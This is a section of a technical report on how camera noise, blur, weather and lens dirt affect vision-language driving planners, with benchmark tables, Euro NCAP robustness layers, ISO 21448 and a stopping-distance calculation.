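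The changes in the last column are smaller than they look. The "5 m" appears to be the square root of the sum of 64 squared distances, one for each planned position, which means a typical gap of only 0.63 metres. An average gap would not fit the other results, because the mean change over all trials was about 10 metres, and two plans that each lie about 2 metres from the recorded path cannot be that far apart on average. If the gap grows steadily, a change of "5 m" leaves the two plans 1.1 metres apart after 6.4 seconds, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj's warning that such a change could carry a car across several lanes is too strong.

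Many of the changes were also harmless. Noise of 10 grey levels changed nearly a fifth of the plans by more than this threshold but raised the average error by only a centimetre, so the new plans were about as close to the recorded path as the old ones. The largest increases in error came when the car had to stop at a signal or follow another vehicle, and these cases matter more for safety than the average does.

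A change in the model's explanation was a useful warning sign that its driving plan had changed too. When noise, fog or a change in brightness altered the explanation, the plan changed by a total of 21.8 metres on average (a typical gap of 2.7 metres), compared with 4.1 metres (a typical gap of 0.5 metres) when the wording stayed the same. In one example with a very noisy image, the explanation no longer mentioned the car ahead and stated, with no sign of doubt, that nothing needed attention.

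Treating every changed explanation as an alarm would catch 79% of the larger plan changes at the weakest noise level, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. At the strongest level, it would catch 63%, with false alarms in 27%. A vehicle has no clean image for comparison, so it cannot use this alarm directly. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from successive frames instead, but have not tested this.

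Writing an explanation made the planner more accurate, but the evidence on whether it also made the planner more robust to noise is mixed. Compared with clean images, the strongest noise raised the error by 0.22 metres in both cases, from 2.01 to 2.23 metres with explanations and from 2.31 to 2.53 metres without them. However, Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the error grew 15% more slowly with explanations between the weakest and strongest noise levels.

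### Noise, blur and weather across planners

Fu and colleagues compared many vision-language-action models on the NAVSIM benchmark, which simulates each plan for four seconds. Other road users keep to their recorded paths, so the test is not fully closed-loop. The benchmark's score, PDMS, runs from 0 to 100. It combines progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision, then multiplies the result by separate checks for collisions and for staying on the road, so a plan that leaves the road scores zero.

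The table shows how many points six of the models lose under each corruption. The noise has a standard deviation of 25 grey levels, equivalent to roughly 10 electrons in a mid-grey pixel:

| Model | Clean score | Noise | Blur | Half brightness | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 2.49 | 5.28 | 9.07 | 32.61 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 1.00 | 2.13 | 2.37 | 12.07 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 0.84 | 1.95 | 0.75 | 2.80 |
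| Qwen-Drive, with reinforcement learning | 90.50 | 0.82 | 2.29 | 0.59 | 1.78 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.91 | 0.44 | 1.67 | 0.51 | 5.82 |
| DriveBase+ | 91.27 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 5.25 |

Noise harms every model less than snow does, and it harms every model except DriveBase+ less than blur does. Fu and colleagues developed DriveBase+ and trained it on blurred and darkened images. It loses much less performance than ReCogDrive-8B under blur and darkness but slightly more under noise, so its training did not transfer to noise.

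In Fu and colleagues' benchmark results, a model that plans better on clean images usually also plans better on noisy ones. Among the ten earlier models, noise reverses the order of only 3 of the 45 possible pairs, while snow reverses 15. Fu and colleagues conclude that a model's clean score does not predict its robustness, which is true of snow but much less so of noise.

A small score loss under noise can mean that a planner makes little use of its cameras. One version of the NoRD model scored 76.57 on clean images and 76.60 on noisy ones. Fu and colleagues replaced every camera image with a plain grey picture, measured how far each model's score fell, and found that this version makes little use of its cameras. Robustness results for planners need this check.

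### Dirt on the lens

*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gives planners information that problems with the vehicle's cameras cannot affect. The system retrieves features of stored street-level photographs for the next 100 metres of the route. It also learns when to ignore these features, such as when a photograph shows the wrong place.

The tests simulated dirt and frost on the lens, not sensor noise. The benchmark, a newer version of NAVSIM, first scores plans for real images and then for synthetic images from slightly different positions and situations. This imitates part of a closed-loop test without running one.

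| Condition | Without stored photographs | With stored photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

On average, the stored photographs reduce the loss from 20.6% to 13.9% of the clean score. Heavy mud accounts for almost two thirds of the points saved. Under frost, the planner with photographs loses slightly more points than the one without (10.5 against 10.3).

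Stored photographs might also help against camera noise, because noise in the live image doesn't affect them. They can show a stop sign or a bend that the noise obscures, but not a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

### What Euro NCAP varies

Euro NCAP, which runs a voluntary safety rating for new cars in Europe, also began to include less favourable conditions in its tests in 2026. The rating covers emergency braking and other assistance systems. Palao, Schram and colleagues write in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the new "robustness layers" are meant to reward systems that work under realistic variation as well as in ideal tests.

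In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues divide the layers into two groups. The perception layers cover the appearance of other road users, rain, fog, dirt, ice, darkness, glare and roadside clutter. The control layers cover the driver's own actions before a crash and small changes in the other vehicle's speed, acceleration, starting position and heading. Manufacturers can demonstrate many of the perception layers with data from public roads, but the control layers generally require tests on a track.

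Perez and colleagues measured how some of these layers affect one production camera and one long-range radar. They mounted both on a car and compared the reported positions and speeds of a target vehicle with satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres. Darkness clearly reduced the camera's detection rate and made its distance and speed estimates less accurate. When the target's heading changed, the camera detected it less often beyond 100 metres and made larger distance errors at closer range. The radar's results hardly changed, except that its sideways errors were larger when the target's heading differed.

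The study concludes that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. The camera's poor results in the dark are evidence against this. The study also left the weather layers to road tests, and it measured only one sensor of each type, so other cameras may do better or worse.

None of these layers sets a noise level that a perception system must withstand. The darkness layer comes closest by specifying an illumination of 1 lux, but the number of photons that reach a pixel at that level still depends on the lens, the exposure time, the headlights and the surface of the object.

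### What ISO 21448 asks

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. It includes "performance insufficiencies" among the causes. A detector that misses people in dim light has such an insufficiency, even if its camera works as designed. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard covers functions that depend on complex sensors to understand the vehicle's surroundings.

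Developers first look for triggering conditions, which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* defines as specific conditions in a driving scenario that can set off a hazardous reaction. A person in a dark coat on an unlit road might be one. Developers then improve the design and test it in scenarios with these conditions. The standard also has a section on acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.

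ISO 21448 offers a framework and guidance, but its stated scope sets no limit for sensor noise. A developer can therefore choose a limit that suits the vehicle, but has to justify it.

### From a noise level to a safe speed

The stopping-distance formula offers a way to choose such a limit. Testers could measure the distance at which a detector reliably recognises a pedestrian at each noise level, then calculate the highest speed from which the vehicle can still stop. Suppose noise reduces this distance from 60 to 40 metres. With a reaction time of 1 second, the highest safe speeds are:

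| Reliable detection distance | Dry asphalt | Wet asphalt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 52 mph | 33 mph |
| 40 m | 40 mph | 26 mph |

A vehicle limited to 25 mph could tolerate this noise on either surface, but one driving at 50 mph could not. Detection would count as reliable only if, once the vehicle is within this distance, the detector never loses the pedestrian for longer than the tracker can follow them without new detections.
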